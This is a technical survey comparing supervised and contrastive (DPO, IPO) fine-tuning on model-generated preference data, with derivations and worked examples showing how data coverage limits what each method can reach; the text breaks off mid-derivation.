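# Contrastive and supervised fine-tuning on model-generated preference data, and the role of data coverage

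## Background: preference pairs, two ways to train on them, and who writes the responses

Preference fine-tuning is one of the last stages of training a language model. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and has usually also been trained on example answers to instructions. Developers then gather two or more responses to the same prompt, have a judge mark which one is better, and train the model on those marks. The judge used to be a person, but in much recent work language models write the responses, and quite often a language model judges them too.

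There are two main ways to learn from such data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the better responses and ignores the worse ones. Contrastive fine-tuning uses both, and trains the model to make the better response more likely relative to the worse one. Contrastive training uses more of the data, but it does not always give better results. In some experiments the two methods perform about equally well. In others, SFT makes a model worse while contrastive training on the same pairs improves it, and there is at least one recent case of the reverse. Much of the explanation is coverage, meaning how much probability the data distribution assigns to the responses that a good model would produce. If the best responses almost never appear in the training data, SFT has few good examples to imitate.

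### Policies, pairs and rewards

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy, and write π(y | x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model just before preference fine-tuning. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one preferred (y_w, for "winning") and one rejected (y_l, for "losing").

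Most of the theory assumes that a hidden score lies behind the marks. In the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, every response has a reward r(x, y), and the judge picks y₁ over y₂ with probability

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. A gap of zero makes the choice a coin toss. A gap of 2 gives the better response an 88% chance, so roughly one mark in eight points the wrong way. Whether real judges behave like this is another matter: Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, note that people who work with a preference dataset often have no means of verifying the assumption.

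### The goal, and two losses

Once responses have rewards, the obvious goal is a policy whose responses score highly. In practice developers add a brake. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from an objective that earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback had already used. The policy π should maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

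where E averages over responses y drawn from π. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another; here it is the average of log(π/π_ref), again over responses drawn from π. The number β sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging that price. The reward is in practice an estimate, reliable only near the responses from which someone learned it, and an unpenalised policy tends to collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, accordingly call the penalised objective a surrogate: what developers finally want is the highest true reward, with no penalty attached.

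The policy that maximises the objective has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

or π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β) for short. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To compute π*, take the probability that each response already had, multiply it by e raised to the power of reward over β, and rescale. A small β makes the multipliers extreme, while a large one leaves the reference policy nearly as it was. A response with probability zero under π_ref stays at zero, whatever its reward.

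SFT makes no use of this formula. It minimises

L_SFT = −E[log π(y_w | x)],

with the average running over the prompts and preferred responses in the data. Researchers call this version of SFT, which discards the rejected half of each pair, Pref-FT. It is the same loss that developers use in the earlier round of training on example answers, applied to different text.

The best-known contrastive method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. It minimises

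L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)))].

The derivation starts by rearranging the formula for π* to solve for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels because it is the same for both responses to a prompt. The remaining terms involve only the policy and the reference policy, so one can fit the policy directly to the preference labels, without training a separate reward model or sampling new responses during training. Other contrastive losses, such as IPO and ORPO, use different formulas but still compare a preferred response with a rejected one.

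### One prompt, four responses

An example with four possible responses, A, B, C and D, shows what the formula for π* does, although real prompts have vastly more. The reference policy gives these responses probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, respectively. The best response has reward 2, the other three have reward 0, and β is 0.5. In the covered case, the best response is B, which the reference policy produces 30% of the time. In the tail case, it is D, which the reference policy produces 1% of the time.

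The best response gets the multiplier e^(2/0.5) = e⁴ ≈ 54.6, and the others get 1. In the covered case, B's weight before rescaling is 0.30 × 54.6 ≈ 16.4 and the rest have a total weight of 0.70, so π* gives B probability 0.959. In the tail case, D's weight is 0.01 × 54.6 ≈ 0.55 and the rest have a total weight of 0.99, so π* gives D probability 0.355.

| Response | π_ref | π* in the covered case (B best) | π* in the tail case (D best) |
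|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.035 | 0.391 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.959 | 0.195 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.059 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.355 |

In the tail case, the optimal policy still produces the mediocre response A more often than the best response, D, because of the penalty. A policy that always answered D would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 0.5 × log(1/0.01) ≈ 2.3, which is a net loss. The penalty for always answering B in the covered case is only about 0.6. Both optimal policies have a KL divergence of about 1.0 from the reference policy, but the average reward is 1.92 in the covered case and 0.71 in the tail case. If the penalty serves only to guard against a faulty reward estimate, as Tajwar and colleagues treat it, then the probability of 0.355 on D is a compromise, and a developer who trusted the reward would want it to be higher.

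The two cases also differ in how many pairs are informative about quality. If the reference policy writes both responses in each pair, 42% of pairs in the covered case compare B with a different response, and only the marks on those pairs give any information about quality. In the tail case, only pairs that compare D with a different response are informative, and they make up 2% of all pairs.

### Three meanings of "the same model"

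The last calculation assumed that the model being trained generates its own data, which is often not the case. The common phrase "data generated by the same model" can mean three different things, and how SFT compares with contrastive training depends on which one applies.

The responses may come from the model being trained, as in the original outline of DPO, which samples two responses to every prompt from π_ref and then collects preference labels. Data are on-policy if developers keep drawing fresh responses from the model as it changes, and offline if they collect the responses once, before training, whoever wrote them. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) came close to isolating the effect of training on self-written text. They had Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts, then trained it on its own answers. SFT lowered its average over eight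 benchmarks from 63.9 to 62.7. DPO raised it to 64.3, with the same answers as the preferred responses and a smaller Llama model's answers as the rejected ones. The gain is small, but it disappeared when they swapped the preferred and rejected responses (63.2). SFT's failure is not very surprising, since nobody had selected the better answers from several, and a model has little to learn from imitating what it already does.

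The teacher is the model that writes responses for others to imitate, and the judge is the model that picks the better response. When one model fills both roles, the responses it would rank highly are likely to be common in the data, and SFT does well. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) found in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that SFT on the judge's own responses matched or beat SFT on a weaker teacher's responses followed by DPO. Coverage is a property of the data, which need not resemble what the model being trained would write. In the four-response example, a teacher that nearly always writes D makes D common in the data, even though the reference policy gives it a probability of only 0.01.

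The comparison of the two losses is cleanest when a third model writes the data and both methods train on the same set, and this setup has also produced the sharpest disagreements. Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a public collection of model-written responses with preference labels, and removed every response from a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 63.9 before training on the remaining data, 56.1 after SFT on the preferred responses, and 64.5 after DPO on the same pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute for AI's family of open 7B and 32B models, describes a similar result with data from a stronger model. Further SFT on reasoning text from Qwen3 32B made the project's already fine-tuned model worse, so the developers paired that text with responses from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B and used DPO.

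SFT can also outperform DPO. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) concerns code infilling, in which a model has to fill a gap in an existing program. Frontier models wrote the rejected completions, which were plausible but wrong. SFT on the correct completions alone scored within one point of ORPO on exact-match accuracy, while DPO on the same pairs collapsed. The proposed explanation is that an infilled passage has to stop at the right place, and DPO can reward text that runs past the gap as long as it differs from the rejected completion. Because this explanation is specific to infilling, the result may not carry over to ordinary conversation, where a few extra words rarely cause problems.

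Many datasets mix these arrangements. Pan and colleagues studied a mixture in which the preferred responses stay fixed while the current model keeps generating new rejected ones. They showed that for small β, the DPO update is then approximately an SFT update on the preferred responses plus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Consistent with this, SFT and this form of DPO scored similarly on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares responses with those of a fixed baseline model. With UltraFeedback prompts, SFT reached a length-adjusted win rate of 35.8% and DPO reached 37.6%. With prompts from Open Assistant 2, another public dataset, the win rates were 18.7% and 19.0%.

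Which model writes the responses can make a large difference, even with the same loss and judge. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on the same prompts with the same judge model, using either existing responses from other models or responses from the model being trained. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose by 9.5 points with its own responses and 3.1 with the existing ones. For an early checkpoint of Zephyr, a 7B model, the existing responses helped more, adding 12.7 points compared with 5.6 for its own. DPO results on model-written data are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model wrote the responses and how good the trained model already was.

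### How the dispute arose

The standard recipe at the start of 2023 had three steps: SFT on demonstrations, training a reward model on preference labels, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. DPO replaced the last two steps with a single loss, and Rafailov and colleagues reported that it did as well as reinforcement learning or better on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The developers of open models such as Zephyr and Tülu 2 soon adopted DPO, using AI models to supply the preference labels, and reported gains over SFT alone. Other groups, also in 2023, kept to supervised training but first filtered or weighted the responses by reward.

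By early 2024, studies had reached conflicting conclusions. Some had found reinforcement learning on fresh samples important, while others had found offline contrastive training good enough. Sharma and colleagues argued that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from comparing it with SFT on a weak teacher's text. They limited this claim to AI feedback, suggesting that people may put less effort into writing demonstrations than the responses they prefer would require, so preference training could add more when the data come from humans.

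Tajwar and colleagues, whose own experiments mostly favoured contrastive and on-policy methods, offered a way to reconcile the results. In theory, the methods all aim at the same optimal policy, but each would need full coverage and unlimited computation to reach it. When either is limited, the choice of loss and the position of the best responses in the data both affect the policy that training produces. In their interpretation, Sharma and colleagues found that the methods performed equally well because the judge model had also written the responses it preferred, so these already lay in the likely region of the data.

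## Supervised fine-tuning on selected samples: what it can and cannot reach

For supervised methods, we can derive exactly how the result depends on which responses the data already make likely. A model samples responses, a rule selects or weights them, and SFT fits the resulting distribution. This distribution is always a reweighted version of the one that produced the samples, so the method's limits depend on how large the weights can get.

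### Sample, score, select, imitate

Pref-FT is the simplest version. It needs no reward model, because the preference label does the selecting.

Best-of-N fine-tuning draws N responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model and trains on the highest-scoring one, or sometimes the top few. Two well-known versions from 2023, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) and ReST (reinforced self-training), repeat this cycle with the updated model. *RAFT* (2023) notes that separating generation from training requires less GPU memory than reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm. It also lets developers inspect the selected responses before training on them, so they may notice if the reward model is giving high scores to poor responses.

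Reward-weighted regression (RWR), which came to language models from robotics, keeps every sample. It multiplies each response's loss by exp(r/β), so responses with higher reward r count more. In the four-response example, the best response counts 54.6 times as much as each of the others.

Tajwar and colleagues write this whole family as one loss:

L = −E[F(x, y) · log π(y | x)],

where the average runs over responses y drawn from π_ref, and F(x, y) is a weight that is zero or positive. For RWR, F is exp(r/β). For the two selection methods, F is proportional to the chance that y survives the selection. Since F is never negative, none of these methods has a term that directly lowers the likelihood of a bad response. A bad response can only lose probability because others gain it.

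### The distribution that the loss fits

To see where this loss leads, multiply the reference policy by the weights and rescale:

π̃(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · F(x, y) / Z(x),

where Z(x) again makes the probabilities sum to one. For a single prompt the loss then becomes

L = Z(x) · KL(π̃ ‖ π) + Z(x) · H(π̃).

H(π̃), the entropy of π̃, measures how spread out π̃ is and does not depend on the policy being trained. Training can therefore reduce only the first term, which reaches zero when π equals π̃. This is Lemma 6.3 in Tajwar et al. This KL divergence is a forward KL because it averages over the target π̃, whereas the penalty in the reinforcement-learning objective averages over the policy being trained.

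RWR is special in this family because setting F = exp(r/β) makes the target π̃ exactly π*, the optimal policy for the penalised objective. *DRIFT* (2026), a method for training models on multi-turn tasks, relies on this equivalence. It samples from the reference policy, assigns the samples importance weights, and runs weighted SFT on the fixed dataset. In principle, supervised learning can therefore reach the same policy as reinforcement learning, but having only a finite number of samples makes this difficult in practice.

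### How much selection can add

Suppose the reference policy writes both responses in each pair. A response y becomes the preferred one if the first draw is y and wins, or if the second draw is y and wins. These two cases are equally likely, so the preferred responses follow the distribution

p_w(y) = 2 · π_ref(y) · P(y beats a random draw from π_ref).

The last factor cannot exceed 1, so Pref-FT at most doubles the probability of any response, however good it is. In the covered case of the example, B wins 88% of comparisons with a different response and half of those with another copy of itself, so it beats a random draw 77% of the time. Its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.46. In the tail case, D beats a random draw 88% of the time, but its probability rises only from 0.01 to 0.018.

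Even in the covered case, many of the responses Pref-FT imitates are mediocre. Response A is preferred in 46% of pairs, as often as B, because most pairs that contain A contain no better response.

By a similar argument, best-of-N multiplies any response's probability by at most N. It can select y only if at least one of the N draws is y, and the probability of that is at most N · π_ref(y). If the scorer makes no mistakes, a best response with starting probability p is selected with probability exactly 1 − (1 − p)^N. With N = 8, this gives 1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94 for B and 1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077 for D.

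| Target distribution | Probability of B in the covered case | Probability of D in the tail case |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Pref-FT | 0.46 | 0.018 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.94 | 0.077 |
| RWR with unlimited samples (equal to π*, β = 0.5) | 0.96 | 0.36 |

In the covered case, best-of-8 gets nearly as far as the optimal policy, so a more elaborate method could gain little. In the tail case, it leaves the model giving a mediocre answer 92% of the time. A developer could raise N, but D would need 284 samples per prompt to reach the probability that B reaches with eight. If D's initial probability were one in a million, it would need nearly three million.

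Real responses are long, so any exact wording has a minute probability. The ceiling still applies, because the same argument works for any group of responses, such as all the correct proofs of a theorem. If a model writes a correct proof one time in a thousand, best-of-8 selection produces a correct proof for at most 0.8% of such prompts. Training for longer on the same data does not help much either, because a model that memorised the selected response for every prompt would have learned D on 7.7% of tail-case prompts and a mediocre response on the rest.

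A good win rate can hide this limit. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) derives how best-of-N sampling changes the probability of each response when rewards have no ties. If y scores higher than a fraction u of the reference policy's responses, its probability is multiplied by N · u^(N−1). With N = 8, a response at the very top becomes eight times as likely, a median response becomes one-sixteenth as likely, and any response below roughly the 74th percentile becomes less likely. The resulting policy beats the reference policy in N/(N+1) of comparisons, or 89% for N = 8, for every prompt and reward function. This win rate shows that the new policy reliably produces responses that rank high among the reference policy's own, but it would be just as high if much better responses existed that the reference policy almost never wrote.

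The same theorem gives the KL divergence from the reference policy as log N − (N−1)/N, about 1.2 for N = 8. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this popular formula is an upper bound, and gives an example in which the divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, however large N becomes. The limit is log 2 when the best response starts with probability one half, because its probability can at most double. Ties push the divergence further below the formula. In the four-response example, best-of-8 moves the policy by a KL divergence of 0.93 in the covered case and only 0.09 in the tail case, where the formula would greatly overstate the change.

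RWR's weights can be arbitrarily large, but they only affect sampled responses. With eight samples per prompt, 92% of tail-case prompts have no copy of D among their samples. Rescaling the weights to sum to one within each prompt gives D an average probability of about 0.07, slightly worse than best-of-8. Without rescaling, a prompt with one D among its samples has a total weight of about 62, against 8 for a prompt with none. The average of 0.36 in the table therefore depends heavily on the few prompts where D was sampled, and the model would have to generalize from them to all the others.

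The obvious remedy is to repeat the cycle with fresh samples. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* that this eventually finds the best response in a simplified setting with a fixed list of possible responses and unlimited samples. Their analysis also shows that a single round on one batch of reward-weighted samples closes at most a certain fraction of the gap to the best possible reward, however many gradient steps the model takes.

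One round of selection is enough when the model that generated the samples already produces the optimum fairly often, but fails when the optimum is rare.

### Why rejected responses become more likely too

Pref-FT has another weakness, which the formulas above do not show. They treat the probability of each response as a separate number, so that raising one must lower the others. But a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses the same parameters for every response, so a training step that makes one response more likely also makes similar responses more likely.

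Suppose the preferred response is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the rejected one is "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Before training, the model opens with "The capital of Australia is" 10% of the time, and then continues with Canberra 50% of the time and Sydney 40% of the time. SFT on the correct sentence mostly teaches the model to open that way. Say it now does so 40% of the time, and then continues with Canberra 70% of the time and Sydney 25% of the time. The probability of the correct sentence rises from 5% to 28%, but the probability of the wrong one also rises, from 4% to 10%. Both increases come from answers that open differently, some of which may have been correct.

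More generally, a small gradient step that raises log π(y_w) changes log π(y_l) by an amount proportional to the inner product of their gradients, which measures how well the gradients align. This inner product tends to be positive when the two responses share most of their wording, or even just their style and length, as pairs that one model writes for the same prompt often do.

Tajwar and colleagues observed the effect in 2024 with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, trained on preference data from AlpacaFarm, a simulated preference-learning benchmark, and with Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback. In both experiments, Pref-FT raised the likelihood of both preferred and rejected responses on held-out prompts, and the difference between their log-likelihoods largely settled near zero. The models had learned what responses in the dataset look like, but little about what separates the good ones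 from the bad ones. The experiments differ in model size, data and the source of the responses, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to one dataset, although both models are small by current standards.

### SFT as a bound on reinforcement learning, and attempts to repair it

Since 2025, several groups have approached the limits of SFT from reinforcement learning. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start with a reward R that is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so that the goal is simply the policy's success rate. The data come from π_ref, so they rewrite that rate as an average over the reference policy's responses:

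J(π) = E[(π(y)/π_ref(y)) · R(y)].

For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Applying this to the ratio π/π_ref gives

J(π) ≥ E[R(y) · log π(y)] + constant.

The average on the right counts only successful responses, so it equals the SFT objective on filtered data up to a constant factor. Improving this objective raises a lower bound on the true success rate. The derivation requires that π_ref can produce every response the new policy can.

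The lower bound is exact only where u = 1, as it is at the start of training. If the model becomes five times as likely to produce a successful response, that response's contribution to the success rate grows fivefold, but under the bound it grows only by a factor of 1 + log 5 ≈ 2.6. The SFT objective underestimates the change more as the policy concentrates on good responses.

Qin and Springenberg illustrate the drawback of discarding failures with a choice between a left lever that succeeds half the time and a right lever that always succeeds. A reference policy generates the data by picking at random, and filtering out the failures leaves twice as many right pulls as left ones. SFT then learns to pull right two thirds of the time, for a success rate of 5/6. The filtered data no longer shows that the left lever is unreliable.

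Qin and Springenberg's fix, importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), multiplies each example's loss by q(y)/π_ref(y), where q is a slightly out-of-date copy of the policy in training. As q approaches the current policy, the bound becomes exact. The weighted old data then stand in for a filtered sample from the current model. In the lever example, if the model fits the weighted data fully before each update of q, the odds in favour of the right lever go from 2:1 to 4:1 to 8:1, and the policy converges to the optimum. A few examples can acquire enormous weights, which increases variance, so the method clips or smooths the weights.

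They tested the method by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated reasoning traces, which they say were generated by Google's Gemini Flash. Compared with ordinary SFT on the same data, the method raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 56.7% to 66.7%. It also raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 60.6% to 64.1%, and on MATH500 from 94.4% to 94.8%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain amounts to three more correct answers. When its developers force the ordinary SFT model to reason for longer before answering, it scores 63.6% on GPQA Diamond, nearly matching the method, and 95.4% on MATH500, slightly above it.

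This experiment also departs from the theory. The weights require the probability that the teacher, Gemini, gave to each trace. Qin and Springenberg had no access to those probabilities, so they used the starting model's instead. Their weights therefore measure how much more probable each trace has become under the model since training began, which is a reasonable quantity to use but not the one in the derivation.

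In an independent comparison, *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) used iw-SFT, with Qin and Springenberg's clipping range, as a baseline for its proposed method, PSFT. The two methods trained similarly, but iw-SFT ended with worse results.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) treats the SFT gradient as a reinforcement-learning update in which only an exact match with the demonstration earns a reward, and each match is weighted by 1/π(y), where π(y) is the probability the model gives the demonstration. A demonstration that the model would write once in a hundred attempts therefore gets a weight of 100. The paper attributes SFT's tendency to overfit rare examples to this weight. To correct for it, the paper proposes dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the model already gives that token. The paper reports better results with DFT than with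 SFT in mathematics, code generation and tasks that combine text with images.

This remedy has a drawback for coverage, because the 1/π weight it removes also enables SFT to learn demonstrations that the model would hardly ever produce. Under DFT, a token with probability 0.01 gets a hundredth of the weight it has under SFT, so the method presumably works best when the demonstrations are already fairly likely. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that DFT optimises a tighter bound than SFT does, but also finds DFT unstable on some tasks. *PriFT* (2026) found that models trained with DFT started reinforcement learning from a higher score than models trained with SFT but gained less from it, especially in the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts. The proposed explanation is that DFT concentrates probability on a narrower set of solutions, which leaves fewer to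 discover in later training.

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) changes the weights in the opposite direction. The paper criticizes SFT for giving the same weight to examples the model has mastered and examples it cannot yet solve. Its method weights each example by one minus the model's current success probability, so an example that the model gets right 95% of the time gets a weight of 0.05 and one that it never gets right gets a weight of 1. This suits rare responses better than DFT does, but it requires the data to contain a correct answer for every prompt. None of these reweighting schemes, including iw-SFT, can help with a tail-case prompt whose samples never included D.

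## Contrastive fine-tuning: what the rejected response adds

When the samples include the best response, a contrastive loss can raise its probability far more than selection can. In the tail case of the four-response example, Pref-FT raises D's probability from 0.01 to 0.018, while DPO, given enough of the same pairs, raises it to 0.355. Yet under some conditions the two methods start with the same update on average, and under others DPO lowers the probability of the responses that the judge preferred. The gradient of the loss explains all three results.

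### The DPO and IPO updates

For a single pair, let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π(y_w | x) and log π(y_l | x) with respect to the model's parameters, and define the margin

m = log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)).

The margin starts at zero and grows as the policy shifts from the rejected response towards the preferred one. In this notation the DPO loss is −E[log σ(βm)]. The derivative of log σ(u) is σ(−u), so

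∇L_DPO = −β · E[σ(−βm) · (g_w − g_l)].

A training step goes against this gradient, so it moves the parameters along g_w, as Pref-FT does, and also against g_l. The movement against g_l is the negative gradient.

The factor σ(−βm) weights each pair. If we treat β log(π/π_ref) as a reward, this factor is the Bradley-Terry probability that the judge would have preferred the rejected response. It is 1/2 at the start of training and shrinks as the model learns the pair. It falls to 0.12 at a margin m of 4 when β = 0.5, and at a margin of 20 when β = 0.1.

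The weight never reaches zero. If one response wins every comparison in the data, no finite margin minimises the loss, and DPO keeps pushing the two responses apart for as long as training lasts. IPO (identity preference optimization) avoids this by setting a target:

L_IPO = E[(m − 1/(2τ))²], with gradient −2 · E[(1/(2τ) − m) · (g_w − g_l)].

IPO's gradient has the same direction as DPO's, g_w − g_l, but its weight falls to zero when the margin reaches 1/(2τ). Beyond that point the weight changes sign, so the update reduces the margin. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes a synthetic test with a fixed list of possible responses in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

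The drawback of a fixed target is that it doesn't account for how far apart the two responses started. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference policy favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2τ) in log-probability, a policy can fit the pair perfectly under IPO and still give the rejected response a higher probability. In the tail case, A starts 60 times as likely as D, a log-probability gap of about 4.1, so a perfect fit to a target margin of 4 would leave A slightly more likely than D.

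### Where DPO ends up with full coverage

Take two responses y₁ and y₂, and let p be the probability that the judge prefers y₁. Averaged over the judge's marks, the DPO loss for this pair is

−p · log σ(βm) − (1 − p) · log σ(−βm),

where m is now the margin of y₁ over y₂. This is smallest when σ(βm) = p. Under the Bradley-Terry model p equals σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), so the best margin satisfies βm = r(y₁) − r(y₂).

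If the data link every response to every other, directly or through a chain of comparisons, then log(π/π_ref) must equal r/β plus the same constant for every response, which is the formula for π*. With full coverage, DPO therefore has the same optimum as the penalised reinforcement-learning objective. This result also requires many preference labels, a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model and a policy flexible enough to represent π*. The DPO loss places no constraint on a response that appears in no pair, and *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that IPO has the same gap.

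In the tail case of the four-response example, DPO can give D more than four times the probability that best-of-8 does, while in the covered case the two methods give similar results. The N-fold ceiling does not apply to DPO because DPO learns from how often a response wins its comparisons. D wins 88% of its comparisons with other responses, however rare those comparisons are.

Rarity still matters because it limits how precisely the data can estimate D's win rate. Among 10,000 pairs for the tail-case prompt, about 198 compare D with something else. Changing the win rate by one standard error in either direction would put D's final probability between 0.26 and 0.46. A sample of 100 pairs would include about two such comparisons. D would win both 78% of the time, and DPO trained to convergence would then push its probability towards 1. Real datasets often have only one pair per prompt, so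 the model has to estimate these win rates by generalizing across prompts.

IPO generally has a different optimum. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that this optimum comes from the same penalised objective, with r replaced by the probability of beating another response from the data, which cannot exceed 1. For a pair in the example with a win rate of p = 0.88, the best margin is (2p − 1)/(2τ), or 0.76/(2τ). Setting τ to about 0.095 gives a margin of 4, which reproduces π* because the example has only two levels of reward. With three or more levels, IPO would generally compress the large differences relative to the small ones.

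### When the two methods take the same first step

DPO and Pref-FT have different optima, but they can start in the same direction. Suppose the model being trained writes both responses in each pair, by plain sampling, and has not yet moved from π_ref. Every margin is then zero and every DPO weight is 1/2, so

∇L_DPO = −(β/2) · (E[g_w] − E[g_l]).

The judge's marks decide which of the two draws becomes y_w and which becomes y_l, but g_w + g_l is the same sum either way. Its average is therefore twice the average gradient of log π(y) over the policy's own samples. That average is zero, because

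Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

So E[g_l] = −E[g_w], and substituting this gives

∇L_DPO = −β · E[g_w] = β · ∇L_SFT.

The expected DPO gradient is β times the expected Pref-FT gradient, and changing the learning rate can compensate for the factor β. The same derivation gives a factor of 2/τ for IPO. These results don't require the judge to follow the Bradley-Terry model, or even to be accurate.

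The rejected response still makes the gradient less noisy. With a finite batch, Pref-FT estimates E[g_w] from the preferred responses alone, while DPO uses half the difference g_w − g_l. Whatever the two responses share, such as a common opening or tone, cancels within each pair in DPO but averages out only over many pairs in Pref-FT. In the four-response example, suppose the model has one adjustable score (a logit) per response and converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. After scaling both estimates to the same mean, the variance from a single pair is 0.57 for Pref-FT and 0.23 for DPO in the covered case, and 0.55 and 0.27 in the tail case. Pref-FT would therefore need 2 to 2.5 times as many pairs for an equally precise first step.

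### Why they separate

The agreement depends on the samples coming from the current policy. As training continues on a fixed dataset, the samples grow stale. One way to see the effect is to split the Pref-FT update into two parts:

g_w = ½(g_w − g_l) + ½(g_w + g_l).

The first part is a contrastive update with a constant weight. The second part raises the probability of both responses, regardless of which one the judge preferred. On average it equals SFT on unfiltered data, so it pulls the policy towards the distribution the responses were sampled from. This pull is zero when they were sampled from the current policy. Once the policy has moved away from π_ref, training on responses from π_ref pulls it back.

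In the tail case, the expected push on D's logit under Pref-FT is 0.0175 minus D's current probability. It starts at 0.0075 and falls to zero when that probability reaches 0.0175. The contrastive part alone would stay at 0.0075 however likely D became. DPO keeps that part but slows it with the weight σ(−βm), which shrinks for the pairs D wins and grows for those it loses. The two sets of pairs cancel out only when D's margin over the other responses reaches 4.

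The expected updates would still match if developers drew new samples and reset the reference policy after every step. If another model wrote the data, the updates would differ from the first step onward, because Pref-FT would begin by imitating that model. This is a likely reason that, in the experiments of Geng and colleagues, SFT on weaker models' responses did so much damage while DPO on the same pairs gave a small gain.

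*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that, early in DPO training, the push towards preferred responses moves the model towards its final state, while the push away from rejected responses moves it in the opposite direction. These roles later reverse. The push away from rejected responses had no clear influence on the model's final state for familiar kinds of prompts, but it did for unfamiliar ones, late in training. The paper suggests that this push may partly explain why DPO generalizes better than SFT.

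### How much the negative gradient widens the gap

Tajwar and colleagues analyse the effect of a single step in their Lemma 6.2. Let the step be η(c₁g_w − c₂g_l), where η is the learning rate and c₁ and c₂ are zero or positive. Pref-FT has c₂ = 0, and DPO has c₁ = c₂. For a small step,

- log π(y_w) changes by η(c₁‖g_w‖² − c₂ g_l·g_w),
- log π(y_l) changes by η(c₁ g_l·g_w − c₂‖g_l‖²).

Subtracting the second change from the first gives the growth of the gap between them. The negative gradient contributes

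η · c₂ · (‖g_l‖² − g_l·g_w).

(The printed proof has c₁ in the first term of this expression, apparently a misprint, but the lemma's conclusion still holds once this is corrected.) The contribution is negative only if g_w is longer than g_l and points in much the same direction. If the rejected response is a random draw from the current policy, g_l·g_w averages to zero, so the contribution is positive on average. Tajwar and colleagues use this to prove that for every preferred response, some rejected response makes the negative gradient help. The lemma does not guarantee that a particular dataset contains such responses.

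When g_l·g_w is zero or negative, the negative gradient also leaves log π(y_w) at least as high as it would otherwise be. But g_l·g_w is often positive for two responses to the same prompt. With c₁ = c₂, both likelihoods then fall whenever

‖g_w‖² < g_l·g_w < ‖g_l‖².

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1). The table gives the changes in units of η times the DPO weight. In the last two rows, the loss is the DPO loss plus an SFT term on the preferred response.

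| Update | Change in log π(y_w) | Change in log π(y_l) | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pref-FT | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| DPO | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| DPO with an SFT term of equal weight | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| DPO with an SFT term of twice the weight | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Pref-FT raises the probability of the preferred response, but raises that of the rejected response even more. DPO is better at ranking the preferred response above the rejected one, but it makes both less likely, so other responses must become more likely.

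### Why both likelihoods fall in practice

Some of the fall is unavoidable when the reference policy wrote the pairs. Over fresh pairs from π_ref, the average change in log-likelihood, taking preferred and rejected responses together, is

E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π),

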